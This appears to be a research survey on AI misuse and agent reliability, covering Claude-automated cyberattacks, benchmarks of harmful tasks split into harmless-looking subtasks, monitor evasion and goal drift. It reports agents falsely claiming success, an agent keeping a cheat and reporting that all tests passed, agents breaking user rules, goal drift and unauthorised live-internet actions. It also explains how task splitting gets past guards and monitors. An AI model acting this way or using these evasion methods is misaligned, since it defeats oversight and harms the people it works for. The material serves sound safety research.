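Some critics went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Graham's sworn testimony a month later makes outright invention hard to believe, though the testimony still comes from the company itself. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, adds little independent support because it relies almost entirely on Anthropic's report. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time.

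Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted attention. Graham said they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported separate criticism of the 80 to 90% figure. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. Anthropic also defined the percentage inconsistently, as a share of "tactical work", of "the campaign" and of campaign tasks. In the two timed examples, people account for about 1% to 14% of the hours, but Anthropic puts their part at 10 to 20% of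 "total effort", so the estimate must include something besides the time spent on steps like these. It seems to exclude the work of building the framework.

The evidence for the figure is also indirect, since Anthropic inferred it from the tempo and number of requests and other activity patterns. A rate of several requests per second rules out a person typing each one, but it doesn't show whether Claude chose the next step or the framework followed a fixed script.

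Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic", that a person reviewed the results before the agent moved on, and that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17% of the targets. This low rate could reflect good defences or an unreliable agent, and Murray suspects that Claude's fabricated results were part of the reason.

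Critics have shown that the percentage is too vague to rely on, but not that people directed each action. For screening, the long stretches between approvals matter more than the exact percentage. Operators didn't have to say anything new during those hours, so a monitor that relied on their messages to detect the purpose would have had little to examine except the framework's prepared tasks and the agent's own actions.

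### How later attackers used the same approach

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, the approach Anthropic had documented in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that supply much of the structure GTG-1002 had to build. The cases show that such attacks no longer require a state's resources, but because they were selected, they can't show how common the attacks are.

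A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its lead agent divided the work among many other agents and saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers and broke into at least 14, a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, although the targets may have been easier. In a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, the operator intervened mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

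People still chose the targets and reviewed the results in these operations. Anthropic also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports. A high autonomy figure is therefore a better guide to how little human effort an attacker needs than to how much damage to expect.

The most useful example of task splitting is an Iranian operation that built surveillance software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into small, ordinary-looking programming requests and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these smaller requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many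 of its requests but not all.

The operators of a network of fake dating apps gave Claude what looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in a single exchange. Still, in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

It is harder to tell how detection has changed. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. The September 2026 report does not say whether that system is in use or how quickly the company caught the later groups. Anthropic now publishes indicators for many of its cases, which addresses the main complaint about the earlier report. It can also require users to verify their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve.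 It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that the attackers used. This is encouraging, but the finding covers only activity that Anthropic detected.

In biology, where the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, Anthropic has concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent. It wants to offer the strongest capabilities only through programmes that use evidence about the account and the institution behind it. Such a check would have made GTG-1002's operators prove that they worked for a security firm. Attackers with stolen access would still get round it, as in the OALABS case. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, stole the key that one victim's software used to connect to an AI model. They then used it to attack other organisations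 under the victim's name for about three weeks.

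## DeCompBench: harmful tasks split into harmless-looking subtasks

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign both divided up their work and lied about its purpose, so the campaign can't show what splitting achieves alone. Researchers had been examining that question since Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that checks on single outputs cannot rule out harmful combinations, because a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble something forbidden. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the pieces can also come from different models. They had Claude 3 Opus write sound programs and the weaker Llama 2 70B edit them, and obtained working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of cases, although neither model alone exceeded about 3%.

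When a harmful task for an agent is split into subtasks, the subtasks are actions that have to work on real systems. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DeCompBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents that refuse a harmful task will carry it out in parts.

### Building the tasks

The agents work in a simulated office that runs real software, including a PostgreSQL database, the code-hosting service GitLab, OwnCloud file storage and a chat system. Kothamasu and colleagues listed 335 actions agents can take there, such as querying a table or posting a message, none harmful in itself. They also wrote 101 attack outlines by hand. Each outline is a graph of steps, with an arrow from each step to any other that needs its output. For example, an agent must find an invoice record before tampering with it.

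A program then assigned a suitable action to each step and discarded duplicates. One language model rejected implausible combinations, and another, GPT-4o, described each remaining attack as a short instruction. After checking every task by hand, the researchers had 253 tasks in eight categories of harm, including data theft, harassment and attacks on software supply chains. Nearly half involve audit tampering or financial crime, so the results apply mainly to misuse of a company's internal systems. In about one in nine tasks, the agent also has to interact with a simulated employee.

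A valid task meets four criteria. The whole task must be harmful. It must take several dependent steps, so that no single action completes it. Each subtask must be harmless when read alone, but together the subtasks must achieve the harm. The whole task must also be too difficult for a weak model without safety training, because otherwise an attacker could use that model and would have no reason to split the task. The subtask criterion is stricter than the formal definition of decomposition, which excludes only a step that achieves the harm by itself.

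The graph guarantees that the steps depend on each other, but not that they look harmless. Adding real names and values can turn a neutral action into "insert a backdated row into audit_logs", which a filter readily rejects. GPT-4o therefore rewrote each task as a sequence of subtasks, using only the harmful task and a description of the environment, as an attacker would. The sequences have three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six.

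DeCompBench determines whether an attack worked by inspecting the environment afterwards. Each task has about four checkpoints, such as a new row in a table or an uploaded file, and an attack counts as a success only if it passes all of them. Fixed rules decide three-quarters of the checkpoints. GPT-4o judges the rest, such as whether a forged document is plausible, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150. Inspecting the environment is more reliable than asking the agent. In one run, the agent misread an employee's reply, used the wrong value from then on, and reported success throughout.

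### Whole tasks compared with split ones

Kothamasu and colleagues gave seven agents every task in two forms, once whole and once as subtasks issued one at a time. They cleared the conversation after each subtask, so an agent could see its earlier work only through the changes it had made to the files and databases. If an agent declined any subtask, they counted the whole task as refused.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
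|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The first six agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones, and their attack success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm. The researchers ran the larger models only once, so differences of a few points between them mean little, but the gap between whole and split tasks is far too big to be noise.

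Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small coding model with downloadable weights, refused few tasks even before they were split. Splitting still doubled its success rate, from 15.7% to 32.0%. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% of whole tasks and 33% of split ones, which suggests that splitting also made the work easier. With split tasks, the agent doesn't have to plan the steps itself. This may also explain some of the other agents' success.

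When agents fell short of full success on split tasks, they had usually tried the task and made a mistake, most often by misusing a service's commands. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused the most split tasks, but they also failed more often without refusing, on 35% and 43% of split tasks, compared with about 26% for the cheaper GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the trajectories, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the higher rate to overthinking. Some of these failures may also have been caution. They counted a refusal only when the agent explicitly declined, so they would have recorded an execution error if an agent quietly left out a step it distrusted.

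The success rates understate how much harm the agents did, because a failed attack could still do damage. In one run, an agent added fabricated records to a database, but the attack counted as a failure because the records reused existing ID numbers and were easy to spot. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of split tasks in full but passed 61.9% of all checkpoints. When GPT-5-mini failed, its first error came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time.

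To check that the whole tasks were hard enough, the researchers also tried a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of the tasks but completed none either, and it passed 5.9% of checkpoints. That meets the fourth criterion for this model, but it is a small model from 2024. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can also download, completed nearly a sixth of the whole tasks. As downloadable models improve, more attackers will be able to carry out harmful tasks without splitting them or using a provider that might notice the splitting.

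### A 3% flag rate over six subtasks

Kothamasu and colleagues tested whether the subtasks looked harmless by running all 1,522 through three guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. They gave the models each subtask without the original task or the surrounding subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%.

A small error rate can add up over a sequence. Suppose a guard passes each subtask with probability 0.97, and its decisions on different subtasks are independent. The probability that it passes all six is

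0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

so it would flag about 17% of attacks at least once. Shorter attacks would pass more easily (91% for three subtasks) and longer ones less easily (76% for nine).

The flags are probably not independent, because the subtasks of one attack share a subject and many names, and the same model wrote them together. A guard that flags one mention of staff salaries may well flag the next, which would concentrate the flags in a few attacks. A 3% flag rate over 1,522 subtasks gives about 46 flags. If each fell in a different attack, 46 of the 253 attacks would be flagged, or 18%. If six fell in each flagged attack, about eight attacks would be flagged, or 3%. The 17% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore near the top of the possible range, and a guard with this flag rate must miss at least four attacks in five however its flags are distributed.

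The guards were right to label these subtasks harmless, because they judged each request alone and honest people ask for the same things. A human annotator who labelled 150 of the subtasks agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time.

The few flags are also less useful than they seem, because if the subtasks really resemble ordinary work, a guard would flag both at the same rate. It would then interrupt about one in six honest six-step projects to catch one in six attacks.

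The guards also read only the requests. An agent carrying out a subtask opens files and receives results that the request doesn't mention, and a monitor that read the tool calls would have this extra evidence. DeCompBench doesn't test such a monitor, so the 97% figure applies only to checks that read each subtask's request by itself.

### Cleared histories and missing controls

Clearing the conversation made low refusal rates almost inevitable, because an agent that remembers nothing and receives a harmless request has no reason to decline. Frequent refusals would have suggested that the subtasks weren't harmless. The success rates are more informative, because it was not obvious that a job split into six pieces, each done by an agent with no memory of the others, would still succeed.

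The two forms of a task also differ in wording. GPT-4o was told to name the harmful act in each whole task, while the subtasks use neutral language. In Golchin and Wetter's chat experiments, neutral wording alone made most attacks succeed. Testing whole tasks in neutral wording would separate the effect of splitting from that of rewording. Without that test, the fall in refusals reflects both, and splitting could account for much less of it than it appears to in the table.

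The cleared history represents an attacker who uses a fresh account for each subtask. It also removes the evidence that a stateful monitor would use. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, proposed that providers keep a record of each user's past queries and judge them together. Kothamasu and colleagues object that an attacker could spread the subtasks over several accounts, or over models from different companies. But they tested no stateful monitor, so their results don't show that one would fail. Separate accounts with the same provider might still be linkable, because every subtask of an attack concerns the same company's databases and files, so the same names would recur in the agent's tool calls.

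In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used hacking exercises to test a monitor that looks for such connections. It groups similar sessions from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. In an initial test, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over separate ones. The researchers then hid attacks in simulated traffic, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. The cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and an ordinary one caught 55%, both with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The gain is worthwhile, but a third of the attacks still got through. Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors with memory do better on decomposition than those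 without.

All 253 tasks in DeCompBench are harmful. It has no control tasks in which an honest user asks for the same steps, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it, and an agent that refused every request would get a perfect safety score. This is a serious gap because honest people also make these requests.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, did collect 11,393 harmless control requests for the same functions that their 91 split attacks needed. They assumed that the provider could not link the attacker's accounts, and required each defence to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests. All ten defences they tried either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. They conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between identities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's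 access programmes collect some evidence of this kind, but only from applicants.

### Spreading a task over one conversation

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, in which the agent can see the previous steps. The benchmark spreads each of 365 harmful tasks, mostly taken from existing collections, over two to seven turns of a single conversation, with a mean of 3.19. The tasks use a file system, a terminal, a web browser, a database and the note-taking service Notion.

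Splitting tasks into subtasks raised attack success by an average of 16 percentage points across six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44.7% of the tasks in one turn and 71.8% over several, while its refusals fell from 43.6% to about 15%. GPT-5.2 resisted better, with its success rate rising from 25.5% to 39.7%, and it still refused half of the multi-turn tasks. The effect doesn't depend on one model's way of dividing tasks, since it also appeared when four security experts who had never seen the benchmark split 100 tasks by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 93% of those tasks when they were split, compared with 39% in one turn.

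Only about 30% of MT-AgentRisk's tasks are decompositions, though. In the rest, the harmful job stays whole and the extra turns conceal it in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69% of the decomposed tasks and 73% of the concealed ones. That difference is within the margin of error, so splitting was no more effective than the other methods of concealment in this benchmark.

The two benchmarks also gave different results on the effect of length. When Li and colleagues extended a subset of tasks to as many as ten turns, attack success increased. In DeCompBench, success had no consistent relation to the number of subtasks. But its longer and shorter sequences come from different attacks, so any effect of length would be hard to detect.

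Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on MT-AgentRisk, which allows a closer comparison.

| Agent | MT-AgentRisk: refused, whole | MT-AgentRisk: refused, multi-turn | DeCompBench: refused, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% | 24.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% | 7.4% | 1.8% |

Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that DeCompBench's subtasks trigger fewer refusals because its design makes them more innocent. Memory could also explain the difference, since an agent in MT-AgentRisk can normally connect the current turn with earlier ones. Kothamasu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the shared conversation in their rerun, and neither team ran the same subtasks with and without history. That experiment would be easy to run and would show how much of the protection comes from the agent seeing the whole task.

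A monitor also has more information when the steps share a conversation. On 100 of the multi-turn tasks, Li and colleagues added a second model that checked each of the agent's steps against a safety policy in light of the trajectory. This reduced attack success from 88% to 16%. LlamaFirewall, a ready-made guardrail that checks both prompts and execution, reduced it only to 85%. Their own defence, ToolShield, has the agent try out each new tool in a sandbox beforehand and write itself notes on how the tool could cause harm. ToolShield reduced attack success to 15% at about half the running cost, and combining it with the second model reduced attack success to 7%.

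The team also tested ToolShield on 170 harmless tasks. The agent refused none of them and completed 94.1%, compared with 95.3% without ToolShield. These were general tasks rather than harmless versions of the attacks, so they may have been easy to tell apart from the attacks. The team did not run the second model on them, so its fall from 88% to 16% has no accompanying false-positive rate. A later study, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), pairs each harmful MT-AgentRisk conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, which makes it possible to measure how many honest users a monitor would interrupt.

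## Experiments on goal drift during long tasks

Even a perfect check of the request would pass a task in which the agent's goal later drifts, because the user is honest. Users who disguise or split a task know what they are doing, so better evidence about them could in principle expose the attack.

Goal drift may also take time to show in the trajectory. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as something that "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". To measure it, researchers need a task in which every action clearly counts for or against the assigned goal.

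### A trading task with two incompatible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first systematic measurement of goal drift, which they define as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Their agent manages a portfolio at a fictional fund called Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation, gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step of the simulation is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and growth forecasts, looks up emissions, and buys or sells stocks. High-emission stocks grow much faster than low-emission ones, so the agent can't serve both goals at once.

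In some runs, the agent receives messages designed to push it towards the other goal. An agent told to minimise emissions might read about a rival fund that prospered after dropping its environmental rules, or get an email from a pension fund that is struggling to pay retirees. Once the agent starts to drift, it reads news articles that praise the new strategy. None of the messages is an order to change goals. Arike and colleagues found that appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

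Other runs require the agent to switch goals. The system prompt tells it to pursue profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers score the ten quarters after it. The longest profit phase averaged about 91,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 115,000 for one model. The longest complete records exceeded 140,000 tokens.

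### Calculating the drift score

An agent may invest imperfectly even when nothing distracts it, so the researchers compare each test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no change of goal. Let α(t) be the money the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal in quarter t, and let θ(t) be the money it has available, including the proceeds of sales. Over the scored quarters, the share of money that serves the goal is

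φ = Σα(t) / Σθ(t)

If φ_b is the share in the baseline run and φ_e the share in the test run, then

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

A score of 0 means the agent did at least as well as in the baseline run, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers average the score over 20 pairs of runs.

In an invented example, an agent told to minimise emissions receives $10 million a quarter, invests all of it, and has a baseline share of 0.95.

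| Quarter | Low-emission purchases | High-emission purchases | φ_e so far | Drift score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $0m | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | $8m | $2m | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | $4m | $6m | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | $2m | $8m | 0.60 | 0.35 |

By the fourth quarter, the agent is putting 80% of its new money into the wrong stocks, but its good start keeps the score at 0.35. A reviewer who saw only the second quarter's $2 million purchase might mistake it for sensible diversification.

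A separate score measures drift through inaction. It is the share of the final portfolio still held in stocks that suit the old goal, minus the same share in the baseline run, and again it can't fall below 0. An agent that spends all its new money correctly but keeps its old oil shares would score 0 for action and above 0 for inaction.

### Which agents drifted

All four models drifted under pressure when the system prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. A firmer prompt telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. Some of the drift under the plain prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager told to maximise profits would still pay attention to angry investors.

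The goal-switching runs all used the firmer prompt, but most of the models still drifted.

| Model | Pressure only, plain prompt, profit goal | Goal switching, firm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through action in 240 runs, and very little through inaction |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift that grew with the length of the profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost none through action but a growing amount through inaction |
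| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one setting and the best in the other, so a single drift score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the task. Across models, drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through action. A monitor that reviews each tool call can miss drift through inaction, because an agent that fails to sell makes no call to review.

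### Why they drifted

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because their instructions were too far back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell substantially on almost every measure, so distance alone was a poor explanation.

They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original runs tended to be the most affected. The researchers concluded that agents drift mainly by matching the pattern of behaviour already in their context, but they called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also flawed because an agent that copies the random strings can't trade at all, and the score counts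 this as maximum drift even though the agent has lost competence rather than changed its goal.

Another experiment, which lacks that flaw, supports the same explanation. The researchers erased the conversation after the profit phase but kept the agent's instructions and portfolio. Drift no longer grew with the length of the phase, which suggests that the record of past behaviour had caused the growth, rather than the complicated holdings.

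They also had models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, while Sonnet showed drift through action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either. A later team focused on this kind of handoff.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) ran the trading task on newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning. All of them showed essentially no drift under 30 quarters of direct pressure to abandon the profit goal. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

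The team then gave the newer models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten more quarters under pressure. The system prompt still set the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

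Newer models had more trouble taking over a task when the goal had also changed. GPT-4o mini spent 16 or 32 quarters cutting emissions, then ten more in which it was supposed to pursue profit, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters after the 16-quarter version, and only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-quarter version. The other models mostly put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones.

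Menon and colleagues used a score that allows for recovery. If S is the money invested in stocks that serve the goal at a given time, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

When the agent has invested all its money, this score equals the share held in the wrong stocks. Ignoring price changes, the agent in the invented example would score 0.40 after four quarters, with $16 million of its $40 million in high-emission stocks. If it moved all of that $16 million into low-emission stocks in the fifth quarter, its score would return to 0. The earlier, cumulative score would still be 0.19.

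Part of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing investments. In one run, Qwen3-235B identified two weak stocks as "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, which might make an employee hesitate too.

All the takeovers under pressure also continued from a single GPT-4o mini run, so they show that a drifting record can mislead a stronger model, but not how often typical records would. In a second simulation, of a hospital queue, most models recovered after the takeover, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift in the pressure version. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would get a bad drift score for conduct many people would consider better, so the score measures departure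 from instructions, not harm.

A simpler test of obedience did not predict which models would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it readily inherited drift from another model's record. A model's own record can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude model consistently kept pursuing profit.

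### Handing work between agents

Many coding tools let users change models in the middle of a task, for example to save money on the easy parts. The takeover results mean that testing each model separately is not enough, because a model that keeps its goal in its own runs may lose it when it continues another model's run. Menon and colleagues advise companies that use several agents on a long task to monitor what each agent inherits.

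One remedy would be to pass on the work without the conversation. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repairs that a cheaper model had begun and a stronger one finished. When the stronger model received the full record, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the two GPT models. When it received the edited files without the record, it recovered 64% and 84%, respectively. The study measured whether the repairs worked rather than whether the agents kept their goals, but it too suggests that a weaker model's record can hinder the model that takes over.

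Removing the record does not remove faults in the work itself. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on tasks in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. Five leading models passed 97% of these tasks when they started from scratch but 81% when they took over from the weaker model. When taking over, Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 64%. The leading models failed 56 of the 165 coding tasks they took over, and in 44 of those the final code still contained the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 identified a faulty test, kept the line that the weaker model had added to pass it, and reported that all tests passed.

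Showing the new model a list of changes helped mainly with one form of cheating. Tests that the earlier model had altered remained in place in 17 of 18 runs without the list and in only 1 with it. The list had less effect on code written specially to pass a faulty test, which remained in 22 of 24 runs without the list and 16 with it.

The conversation may also be the only place where the user stated a rule. Agent software often replaces a long history with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that these summaries frequently leave out such rules. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in view, but broke it in 30% of runs after one round of summarising. The model that wrote the summary affected violations more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke a set of company-specific rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Reinserting the rule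 after each summary brought violations back to zero.

These results favour handing over the user's original instructions word for word, the files and a list of changes, but not a weaker model's conversation. None of the studies tested that combination. Leaving out the conversation would be a poor choice when a stronger model hands work to a cheaper one, since Ganz and colleagues found that the cheaper model benefits from the stronger one's record.

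### Error, overreach and injected instructions

Goal drift is narrower than drift in general, which also includes mistakes and overreach. Failures that look similar can need different remedies, so it helps to know what the agent was trying to achieve when it went wrong.

Honest errors are easy to confuse with drift because they also become more common in longer tasks, but an agent that makes one is still pursuing its goal. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success fell with task length on tasks that were not trivial for the model, and that one misapplied edit could invalidate every later step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that fell into loops they rarely escaped while running a simulated vending-machine business, with no clear link to how full their memory was. The drifting traders moved towards a particular other goal, whereas mistakes like these need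 not favour one.

An agent's own explanations can help to distinguish deliberate rule violations from failures to follow the rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) checked code for violations and also had a second model look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. Some violations in runs without pressure appeared only in the code check, which suggests that the agent failed to follow the rule rather than decided against it.

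*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes overeager agents, which keep the user's goal, from agents that act towards goals of their own. If a trading agent's goal were to cut emissions, borrowing money without permission to cut them faster would be overeager, while buying oil stocks because investors complained would be goal drift. Reminding an overeager agent of its goal may not help, because it is already pursuing it. It needs clearer limits on its permissions.

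The emails in the trading task contain arguments for another goal but no instruction to adopt it, so drift there is distinct from prompt injection. The distinction is less clear in Saebo and colleagues' coding experiments. They placed comments in the code that contained arguments against the agent's rules, and some were outright commands, such as an order not to add passwords to a file. An agent that obeyed this comment might be drifting towards a value it already favoured or following an injected instruction, and its actions would look the same. Rerunning the task with the argument but without the command would help distinguish the two explanations.

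### Drift in ordinary work

Arike and colleagues acknowledge that few real agents face two incompatible goals and a stream of messages urging them to abandon one. The trading task probably overstates drift for that reason. It may also understate drift, because the correct trade is always fairly clear and an agent can check its choice against one sentence in the prompt, whereas ordinary instructions are vaguer and tasks can run to millions of tokens. Menon and colleagues also found signs in a few transcripts that models suspected a test, which could have increased or reduced drift.

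Resisting goal drift in one simulation doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it in another. GPT-5-mini resisted drift in the trading task, but in one of Saebo and colleagues' coding experiments its rate of rule violations rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth of twelve requests. The system prompt told it to favour speed over repeated security checks, while the code included comments with arguments for security. The agents they tested mostly drifted towards security and privacy and seldom away from them, so a goal that conflicts with a model's training may be harder to maintain.

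*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from ordinary conditions, with neither pressure nor a competing goal. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, harmless conversation about unrelated things, the user asks the agent to resume but doesn't repeat the rule. The researchers built 103 such scenarios and ran each with a short or long history, and with the rule repeated or not.

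GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs in three of the four versions, and in 12.4% when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. The rate was 11.5% under a stricter count, which required the agent to finish the same task safely when the user did repeat the rule. The other six models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. These agents overlooked a limit rather than adopting a new goal, but the user would be just as surprised by the deleted emails.

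The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length of the trading runs. This seems to conflict with Arike and colleagues' finding that distance from the instructions mattered little, but their filler was one repeated token, which is easy to ignore, and their goal was in the system prompt. Shen and colleagues used realistic conversation and a rule from an earlier exchange, which is closer to how people work with agents.

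Small risks of breaking a user's rules add up over a long task. Shen and colleagues prove that this holds even when the risks are not independent, provided they never fall below some fixed level. If the risk is at least 1% at each of 200 opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is at least about 87%. The risk might fall below that level if the user repeats the rule or the agent checks it before acting. Shen and colleagues built a defence that stores the user's rules, restores the relevant ones when a task resumes, and checks each proposed action against them. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in their tests, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

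## Unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The agents that drifted in the trading task were investing simulated money, but in July 2026 agents on an authorised security test tried to deceive real people while pursuing the goal their testers had set. The testers worked for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what leading AI models can do. In its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

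### The tests and the count

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data called a flag. In July it was comparing a new range with an existing one. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Because AISI is a trusted testing partner and had described its purpose truthfully, a check on the declared purpose would have given no reason to stop the runs.

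| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

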